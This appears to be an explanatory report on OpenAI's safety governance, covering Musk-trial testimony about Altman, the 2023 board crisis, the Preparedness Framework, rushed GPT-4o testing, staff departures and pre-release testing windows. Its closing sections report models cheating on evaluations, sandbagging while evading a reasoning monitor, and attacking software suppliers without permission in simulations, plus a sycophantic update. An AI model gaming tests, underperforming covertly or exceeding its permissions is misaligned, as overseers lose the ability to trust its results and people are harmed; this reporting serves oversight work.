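The third dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

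Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. As a precaution, she had the panel review the model. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony, which was played to the jury on video.

If Murati is right, GPT-4 Turbo did get its review. The next day, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave the jury a different impression by asking David Schizer, an expert on non-profit organisations, to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that Schizer thought no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer may be sound, but the first assumption conflicts with Murati's sworn account.

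Murati now runs a competitor to OpenAI, which could give her a reason to make Altman look bad. But saying the review never took place would damage him more, so she is fairly credible when she says it did. She cannot prove that he lied, because she knew what each man had told her but not what they had said to each other. Kwon might have offered Altman a tentative opinion that Altman then repeated as a ruling.

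The same episode appears in a 52-page memo that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, wrote for three fellow directors in 2023. He put it under a heading that accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion. The memo does not corroborate her testimony. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said under oath on 1 October 2025 that every screenshot in that part came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the panel, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. He said he had since "learned the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

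The panel could review only the models somebody sent it. In this case a senior executive doubted what Altman, the chief executive, had told her, so she asked Kwon, the lawyer, herself and sent the model for review. A more junior employee might have taken Altman's word, and the panel might never have known that it had missed a model. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by requiring Kwon to sign any exemption.

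### What the directors could do

OpenAI's directors formally had more power than the Deployment Safety Board. They ran the non-profit that controlled the business, and they could appoint and dismiss its chief executive. They could also decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, and Microsoft's licence would not cover any such system.

Despite these powers, OpenAI did not need the outside directors' approval to release a model, and nobody told them about ChatGPT before it launched. McCauley testified that their main way of overseeing the business "was being called into question" because they did not trust the information they were getting. They could ask for better reports, but most of those would also come from Altman.

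Sutskever had been thinking about replacing Altman for at least a year. He testified that he was waiting until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which became true after several people left the board in 2023. He took his concerns to Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who asked him for evidence. He sent his memo so that it would disappear after they read it, because he was afraid it would leak. He kept the discussions from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make them disappear".

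The directors' own seats were also in dispute, and a director who can be removed for criticising the company in public is not very independent of it. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point told Altman that he supported removing her. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Altman lied to another director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner gone.

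### The dismissal and Altman's return

The directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They cited no particular incident or product. Toner later testified that they had acted on a pattern of behaviour rather than a single event. The Indian test was one of their concerns, but they did not fire him to block a launch.

Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Within days, more than 750 of them had signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Many had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal came during an offer to buy employees' shares. But money was not everyone's reason for signing. According to SarkariForms, Campbell testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end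 up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, and the directors made her interim chief executive, but she wanted Altman back. She testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the directors had not followed a process that people could trust. Sutskever himself signed a petition for Altman's return.

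Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, made the employees' threat believable. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning of the dismissal, according to Courthouse News. By the next day his lawyers were preparing papers for a new company to house Altman's team, and he offered jobs to Altman, to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to anyone who left with them. According to California Insider, he explained that he did not want recruiters to hire away the staff, and complained that the directors would not give him a straight answer. Microsoft also had a large investment to protect. Nadella testified that the company had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reports.

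Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial* reports that McCauley remembered Nadella wanting "to restore things to as they had been", while Nadella denied ever demanding that the directors reinstate Altman. Whether he did probably made little difference to the outcome. OpenAI's employees could see that they had jobs waiting at a company that already had the right to use OpenAI's models, so leaving would hurt them less than it would hurt the directors.

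Sutskever testified that, over the weekend, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea and thought Toner was the most supportive of it. The talks ended quickly, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles that he could not identify.

Sutskever described a meeting at which executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in substance, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. That position is coherent for a charity meant to make AI benefit humanity, since such a charity could in principle do more harm by continuing than by closing. But closing OpenAI would not have stopped the work, because most of the same people would have built similar models at Microsoft, with no non-profit directors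 above them.

Later that week the directors gave in. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Campbell testified that she was concerned because their replacements did not have the same kind of safety experience.

Sutskever said in his deposition that the process had been "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced". He had suggested in his memo that the directors talk to certain people, but he did not know whether they had, and he could not recall discussing it with them. Interviews might have given the directors a firmer case to present to the staff, and would also have shown whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through its review. The directors needed to know that before they relied on the episode.

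Better preparation might not have been enough, because dismissing a chief executive is too drastic a response to most disputes about products. The directors would have struggled to justify firing Altman over one low-risk test in India or one inaccurate report about approvals. They could only let such incidents accumulate, and then ask hundreds of employees to accept the loss of their leader because of a pattern those employees had not seen. If each major launch had needed the directors' approval, they could have delayed a single product until they had the facts. Employees would have been much less likely to threaten to resign over a delay of a few weeks. Investors would still have objected, and directors who relied on Altman for information might have approved the launch anyway.

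The new directors set up a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The New Yorker found that many current and former employees were shocked by how little the company disclosed afterwards, and Mowshowitz noted that the investigators never released a report. OpenAI later created its Safety and Security Committee.

### The verdict

The safety disputes were only part of Musk's evidence at the trial. His claims included breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and he also sued Microsoft for allegedly helping (Quartz, 2026). He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI argued that he was mainly trying to damage a competitor.

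In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, and the judge accepted that finding. The defendants therefore won, and the court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose.

The court also did not decide whether Altman had lied to Murati or misled the directors about the three enhancements, or whether Microsoft had broken an agreement by testing GPT-4 in India. The jury did not have to consider whether the Deployment Safety Board could have stopped a release that both companies' executives wanted. The witnesses gave their statements under oath, and the lawyers could challenge them, but no judge or jury has ruled on which of the conflicting accounts is true.

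## Written thresholds, GPT-4o and the departures of 2024

In December 2023, a month after OpenAI's directors fired and reinstated Altman, the company adopted a policy that would bar a model from release if its test scores were bad enough. OpenAI (2023) labelled this first version of the Preparedness Framework a beta and called its thresholds speculative. The company first had to apply them to a major launch five months later, with GPT-4o. By the end of 2024, many of its best-known safety researchers had left.

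### The first Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's staff would track four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, persuasion, "model autonomy", and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Autonomy meant a model's ability to gather resources, copy itself or do AI research without human help. Testers rated a model's danger in each category at one of four levels, and the highest rating became its overall rating.

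| Level | Example from chemical and biological weapons | If a model reached this level before safeguards | If it was still there after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps no more than a textbook or search engine | No special step | OpenAI could release it |
| Medium | Helps experts make a known weapon | No special step | OpenAI could release it |
| High | Helps someone with basic training make a weapon | OpenAI had to tighten security against theft | OpenAI could develop it further but not release it |
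| Critical | Helps anyone make a known weapon | OpenAI also needed dependable evidence that the model would not start such tasks unless told to | OpenAI could do neither, apart from work to make it safer |

Suppose testers train a copy of Heron, the imaginary model, for biology, and it scores "high" without any safeguards. OpenAI must then protect the weights from theft, but it can still plan a launch. Engineers add refusals and filters, and testers repeat the evaluations. If Heron now scores "medium", OpenAI may release it. Limiting the launch to trusted customers could also lower the score. The second score is only as reliable as the testers' attempts to get round the safeguards, because a user who gets past them has the model that scored "high".

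The Safety Advisory Group advised, the chief executive decided and the directors could reverse his decisions, an arrangement OpenAI kept in 2025. The Preparedness team, which ran the tests, would also send the directors a monthly report, and the directors would get the relevant documents without having to ask. In 2023 they had depended largely on Altman for such information.

This policy barred executives from releasing a model that scored "high" after safeguards. But the leadership also had the final say on changes to the scorecard, so an executive who disagreed with a score could approve a lower one, even against the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. The directors could have stepped in if they had noticed the change in the paperwork.

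Read strictly, the policy required OpenAI to test a model before launching it, since a model needed a score of "medium" or below and an untested model had no score. But it set no minimum time for the tests. OpenAI also planned safety drills, ideally at least once a year, partly to see how its procedures held up under "the pressures of our business or our culture".

### Nine days in May

GPT-4o could take in text, images and sound, and reply in text or speech. OpenAI presented it in a live webcast on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's developer conference, but at first released it with text replies only.

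Some members of the safety team felt that OpenAI's leaders had pushed them to rush the tests to meet the launch date, three unnamed people told The Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal. The testers fitted the framework's evaluations into a single week, and OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, but many were dismayed that the company treated its new procedure as an afterthought.

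Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, reported that the testing took nine days and that people worked more than 20 hours a day. Their source said safety staff pleaded with Mira Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them, over the commercial teams' objections, but this time she told them the date could not change. According to these sources, OpenAI wanted to draw attention away from Google. The company denied this and said only its own safety and readiness processes determined when it released a model.

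Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokeswoman, told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. A representative of the Preparedness team, also unnamed, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests but that the timing was "squeezed". His team had done dry runs in the preceding weeks and lined up human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested.

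The fallback makes the party look less damning, because OpenAI had something to launch whatever the tests showed. It was also sensible, since it let a reviewer reject the newest version without cancelling the event. More worryingly, the Post also reported that the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. The group's review was the main point at which people outside the testing team could object, and the launch date shortened that too.

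On 21 May, before the Post's article appeared, OpenAI (2024) publicly acknowledged that for its next frontier model it would need to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches".

### What the system card added

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) came out on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. OpenAI reported that it had evaluated the model throughout development, including "a final sweep before model launch". The Safety Advisory Group had recommended rating the model borderline "medium" for persuasion and "low" in the other three categories.

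Given ten attempts at each hacking exercise, GPT-4o solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at university level and 1% at professional level. It scored zero in 100 trials testing whether it could copy itself and gather resources. Testers need less time to establish that a model is weak than to settle a close case, so a hurried week may well have been enough for these categories.

Some of the outside testing came too late to affect the launch. Red-teaming continued until late June, much of it on speech, which OpenAI was still holding back. METR and Apollo Research tested GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released the text version. METR gave it 86 tasks and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. If it had found one, OpenAI would have had to restrict or withdraw a model that people were already using.

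Other tests take time no matter how many people work on them. To see whether the model's speech could change political opinions, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 Americans and questioned them again a week later. Conversations with GPT-4o shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with a person did. OpenAI could do this study properly because it had delayed the voice feature. A study of the same design would have taken nearly all the time available to test the text version.

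The persuasion rating was the only close one. Text from GPT-4o was no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but it was more persuasive in three of 12 comparisons, which put the model just above the threshold for "medium". After the launch, according to Kahn and colleagues' source, a researcher told others at the company that the model might deserve a "high" rating. If confirmed, that rating would have barred OpenAI from offering GPT-4o without stronger safeguards. OpenAI replied that the higher scores came from a flaw in later tests.

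OpenAI is probably right about the rating, judging by its published definitions. A "High" rating meant that a model could persuade people as well as someone able to change opinion across a whole country, and GPT-4o had roughly matched a good article. The company also argued that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely, but this is poor evidence about persuasion because people misled by a chatbot often do not know it. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and in the same month had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that flattered its users (Georgetown Law, *Tech Brief*).

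### Sutskever, Leike and the promised computing power

OpenAI announced Ilya Sutskever's departure the day after it launched GPT-4o, and Jan Leike resigned the same week. The two had led the Superalignment team, about 25 people who studied how to control future AI systems that might be smarter than all humans combined. The team did not approve launches, but the Preparedness team could consult it, among others, about safeguards.

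Sutskever had not returned to work after Altman's reinstatement in November 2023, although the timing of his exit made it look like a response to GPT-4o. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that he had no access to his team's work after that, so he could not watch the tests. He had also distrusted Altman well before the tests. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, relays an account from The Atlantic in which Sutskever said in 2023 that Altman was not the person who should have "the finger on the button for AGI".

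Leike had stayed at work and could see how OpenAI treated his researchers. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", according to Fortune (2024). His most specific complaint was that his team had struggled to get computing power.

When OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to that. Executives also routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Five of the six said the shortage got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal. With Sutskever gone, the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the trouble had existed from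 the start.

One source also said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant a fifth of the computing power every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1 or 2% a year at first and most of it in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024, when it disbanded the team before most of the computing power was due. The company did not respond to Kahn's questions.

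The sources' accounts are good evidence that OpenAI gave long-term safety research less than the public had reason to expect, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone tested GPT-4o properly. They are also relevant to how much to trust the framework's thresholds, because OpenAI had published a precise number and then never settled how to measure it.

William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned in February 2024, complained specifically about launches. In a podcast interview that the Post quoted, he described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left three months before GPT-4o came out, so he must have been talking about earlier products.

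### Brundage, Campbell and Adler

Miles Brundage knew much more about how OpenAI released models. During his six years there, his teams started the outside red-teaming programme and led work on the first several system cards. By 2024 he was advising executives and the board on whether the company was ready for AGI, and he had told them where he saw gaps.

Brundage left in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he explained that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too much for him, that he wanted to be independent of the industry, and that he had already given most of his advice. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial. He also warned that AI companies have incentives to cut corners, but said he did not mean OpenAI in particular. He praised OpenAI's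 growing investment in safety and encouraged most people who could work there to do so.

Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, suggested a more ordinary motive for Brundage's departure. OpenAI had narrowed his job over the years and had just moved his economics researchers under its new chief economist. Brundage had not commented on that theory when the article appeared. OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his new work, which suggests he left on good terms.

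OpenAI split up Brundage's AGI Readiness team and gave its members the chance to find other jobs in the company. Rosie Campbell had joined in 2021, when OpenAI still approved its customers' apps one by one, to help set up safety rules for the API. She later worked closely with Brundage. She saw no other job at OpenAI that would let her continue the same kind of research, and left at the end of 2024.

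In 2026 Campbell told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products. She said it would be hard to achieve the company's mission without work like her team's, according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, but she had told colleagues much the same when she left. Her team mostly studied systems more powerful than those on sale, so its closure probably mattered less for the next launch than for later, more dangerous ones.

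Steven Adler was probably the closest of these five to day-to-day launches. He worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Researcher Resigns Citing Fear Of AI's Rapid Development* (2025), and his LinkedIn profile also listed safety programmes for product launches, according to OODA Loop. He left in mid-November 2024, after four years, and announced it in January. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, reported that he called the global race towards AGI a "very risky gamble". He was criticising every laboratory in that race, not a particular OpenAI launch. In April 2025, he accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" when it revised the framework, though he was glad overall that it had been willing to update it.

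### Exit agreements and the right to warn

Before May 2024, outsiders could learn little from a former employee's silence. OpenAI required departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company or mentioning that the ban existed. Those who refused to sign would lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned, and those who signed but broke the agreement could lose it too.

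Vox revealed these terms that month. Altman replied that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", as Kahn reported. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and was changing its paperwork, and he invited former employees with concerns to contact him. The threat could still have deterred criticism even if OpenAI never carried it out. Former employees who criticised the company in those years risked a lot of money, which is a reason to take their criticism seriously.

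On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of them anonymous, published an open letter on the "right to warn". They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that stopped people from criticising the companies over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked for protection for employees who went public after other channels had failed. Futurism reported that they described a culture of retaliation that silenced safety concerns.

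Under these proposals, a tester who thought a launch was unsafe could have taken the objection to someone outside the company, but could not have stopped the launch. The letter might still have strengthened review, because executives have more to lose by overruling a tester if a regulator may hear about it.

### Did the departures weaken the review?

Around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left in the few months up to August 2024, according to Meyer. Kahn and colleagues reported that OpenAI's total staff grew from fewer than 800 to nearly 1,800 in roughly the ten months after Altman's reinstatement. We therefore can't tell from the departures how many people were available to test a model unless we also know how many safety staff the company hired. The departures are also hard to interpret without the departure rate in other departments.

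Several of those who left had other reasons to go. Rival companies wanted to hire them, and both Leike and John Schulman, the co-founder who had backed ChatGPT's early launch, went to Anthropic. Schulman had been due to take over Leike's duties, according to TechYes, but he resigned in August, saying he wanted to focus on safety research and hands-on technical work. The dispute of November 2023 had also divided people. Fast Company Middle East noted that Leike's name was not on the staff letter demanding Altman's return. Someone in his position might have left in 2024 even if every test had run for months.

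Many knowledgeable people stayed. Joshua Achiam took on some of the AGI Readiness team's projects and was still at OpenAI, as its chief futurist, when he testified at Musk's trial in May 2026, according to The American Bazaar (2026). The representative who had found the GPT-4o week intense also said that top executives fully supported his Preparedness team. Both men had jobs at OpenAI to protect, so their staying is no better evidence of the quality of the reviews than the resignations are.

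Some employees who stayed told Kahn and colleagues that they hoped the departures would reduce conflict, because they considered some of the people leaving too worried about safety and reluctant ever to release anything. These comments are stronger evidence of weaker review than most of the resignations are. If the people most willing to object leave, those who remain can follow every step of the framework and still recommend against a launch less often. The same employees might answer that executives learn to ignore a reviewer who objects to everything.

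None of the five could veto a release in 2024. Leike and Adler could supply evidence or complain, and Brundage and Campbell could advise. Sutskever had only one of several votes on the board, and only until November 2023. They could influence a launch if an executive was willing to listen, as Murati most clearly had been. She had delayed launches so that testers could finish, and in 2023 she sent GPT-4 Turbo for review after checking what Altman had told her.

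Murati resigned in September 2024. Her spokesperson denied that pressure over launches was a reason. Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, who ran post-training, announced their departures the same day. Altman told staff that he would oversee the technical teams himself for the time being. The testers had lost a senior executive who sometimes got them more time, and they now worked under Altman, who made the final decision on releases. This probably affected the review of ordinary launches more than the end of the Superalignment team did.

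### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, 15 days after the GPT-4o launch. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other first members were his fellow directors Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The board gave them 90 days to examine the company's safety processes, including a procedure in which Altman made the final decisions, and to recommend changes. The heads of several OpenAI teams were to help them.

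On 16 September OpenAI made the Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Altman left, D'Angelo and Seligman remained, and the fourth member was Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency. OpenAI's leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major models. Together with the full board, it could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns, a power that agreements with state officials later reinforced. Its members, unlike those of the Safety Advisory Group, did not work for the chief executive, though they relied on his staff for their briefings.

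Four days before this change, OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a model designed to be better at reasoning, logic and mathematics. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman had pushed for a fast launch to impress investors. Many of the teams under Murati thought the model was not ready, and some employees thought it was not safe enough, but the company overruled them. Post-training normally finishes before a launch, but it was still going on weeks after this one.

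Kolter and Nakasone defended the release, telling Fortune in a statement that it had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations". Kahn and colleagues' article leaves unclear whether anyone had told the two directors about the employees' objections before o1 was released.

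## How long models are tested, 2023 to 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do without human help, received o1-preview on 3 September 2024 and stopped testing on 9 September, three days before OpenAI released the model. METR found that o1-preview did no better than the best public models it had already evaluated, but could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities. A few days of tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but ruling one out usually takes longer because testers have to make sure that poor results don't come from using the model badly.

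### Testing windows

Companies seldom publish a full timetable of their tests. Most of the durations below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, for which miclchen used an AI model to research the testing periods disclosed in system cards and by outside testers, then spot-checked the results. The durations cover only outside testers, and a company's own staff may have had longer.

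The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body, and SecureBio is a non-profit that studies biological risks. "Unknown" means the answer is not clear from the table's sources, though the developer may have published it elsewhere.

| Model and release | Outside tester | Time allowed | Version and access | Final model tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Invited experts | Six months, by press accounts | Pre-release versions | Unknown |
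| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier version | No |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Pre-release access, including the model's written reasoning | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Unknown | Unknown |
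| Gemini 3, late 2025 | UK AISI | Unknown | Pre-release access | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Less than 12 days | Two pre-release versions | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | UK AISI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release versions | Unknown |
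| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Unknown | Final version, a copy without the usual refusals, and raw reasoning | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI | "Limited", number of days unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | Unknown | Pre-release versions with and without safeguards | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None before release, by press accounts | None | No |
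| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, autumn 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The time METR had to test OpenAI's models grew from about a week in September 2024 to about three weeks in August 2025. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before the launch. A European Union code of practice published that month calls 20 business days of testing appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers. METR later spent two weeks testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model OpenAI released in November.

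Anthropic gave outside testers less time. UK AISI got an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch in September 2025, and Anthropic called this "fairly short notice". UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of what the European code recommends. miclchen's list has only one duration for Google, "a number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024.

GPT-4's six months cover a whole programme of testing, while METR's three weeks cover the work of only one of several groups that tested GPT-5, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The length of GPT-4o's testing depends heavily on which tests are counted. Outside red-teamers had versions of the model for about ten weeks before the launch, but OpenAI's staff squeezed the formal tests for catastrophic risks into one week.

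Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models deceive or work against their users, received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It decided that the experiments it needed would take significant time, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. The missing assessment had no visible effect on the release date, though it might have delayed the launch under a rule requiring evidence of safety.

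Testers also need the right access. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning and caught many cases of cheating on the tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that this review made it seem unlikely that GPT-5 was underperforming on purpose. UK AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that acts on websites for its user. It had copies that did not refuse requests and could see the safety monitor's private reasoning. It found more than a dozen weaknesses, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, and OpenAI changed its products and retrained its filters. Testers with access only to the public product might well have found fewer weaknesses, even with twice as many days.

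Governments are responsible for some of the gaps in the table. In January 2026 a member of the British parliament asked whether UK AISI had tested the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had tested Gemini 3. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary".

That April, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get Anthropic's Claude Mythos for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In September, Anthropic reportedly left UK AISI out of pre-release testing for Mythos 5.1, which had not happened before with an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from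 UK safety testing body*. Former OpenAI adviser Miles Brundage called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" in a post quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

### The Financial Times report

In April 2025, days before OpenAI launched o3, the Financial Times published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). Eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to evaluate new models, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers got less than a week. One person involved with o3 said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important," according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

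The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports two other complaints from the sources. The first was that OpenAI had promised to build special versions of its models to test for misuse, but had done so only with older, weaker models. For example, it could train a copy further on biology to see how much that copy would help someone make a weapon. Such tests need custom data and outside experts. The safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model, included such a result for GPT-4o but for no newer model.

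OpenAI also tested checkpoints (snapshots of a model from before training had finished), a practice that a former technical employee called bad. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. This may often be true, but outsiders can't confirm it unless someone repeats at least some of the tests on the released version.

METR had o3 for two or three weeks, longer than the "days" in the article. Both accounts can be right, because different groups got the model at different times. METR also thought its testing time was short. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's warning that it had used only simple supporting software and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores.

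Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. It also said that no standard required tests on specially trained copies, and that the company followed best practice and disclosed its methods.

### What automated tests can replace

According to the Financial Times' sources, testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into their work. They would have missed those abilities if they had been given three weeks, the longest period in the table for any later model. This is the best evidence against OpenAI's reply, but it's incomplete. The press summaries do not identify the abilities, and in 2022 testers were still inventing their methods. Once somebody has found a problem, a program can check the next model for it in hours.

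OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how extensively the company had automated testing by September 2026. Programs retried known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), varied them, and searched for new ones. One part of this work used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single A100, a chip widely used for AI. Running 10,000 of these chips at once could finish that work in 20 hours, so OpenAI can shorten some testing by using more computing power. The search found new jailbreaks, and OpenAI then added protections against them.

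Automation can also speed up open-ended investigation. OpenAI's experts asked GPT-6 Astra to break into a widely used browser and supervised it without giving it ideas. It took 29 hours to build a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. An experiment like this fits easily into a two-week testing window.

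Working out what the scores mean takes longer. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, below the 80% threshold at which OpenAI would suspect a dangerous level of ability. But it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, to be cautious, the score rose to 90%. The same automated run therefore produced one score below the threshold and one above it, and a person had to decide which to use.

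In another test, the model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. It was not supposed to know that only one would, but some earlier versions of GPT-6 Astra worked this out from a label in the test's software that contained "single_true". OpenAI noticed this when it analysed transcripts, and retired the test partly because of it. It also dropped several hacking tests because its models had become too good at them for the scores to be useful.

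METR had a worse version of this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave the model to selected partners on 26 June 2026, according to R&D World. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures reliable, and relied partly on test scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others.

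A model could also do badly on purpose, and running the same tests for more days would not help much to detect this. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. OpenAI conceded that if the model covertly tried to underperform, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

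UK AISI had too little time before GPT-6 Astra's launch on 3 September to complete the tests in which the model carries out long tasks, so it made no claim about how well a monitoring system could follow the model overall. On 28 September, 25 days after the launch, AISI published an evaluation that found the model attacked software suppliers without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI's card, published at launch, had described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. Both findings could be correct, since they come from different tests.

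OpenAI's reply is therefore convincing about dangers that testers already know how to measure, but much weaker about new kinds of failure, which were a large part of what GPT-4's testers had to look for. METR also thinks that no testing period before release is enough by itself, because outsiders need to see what happens inside a company to judge whether a model has learned to hide its faults.

### Fifteen models at once

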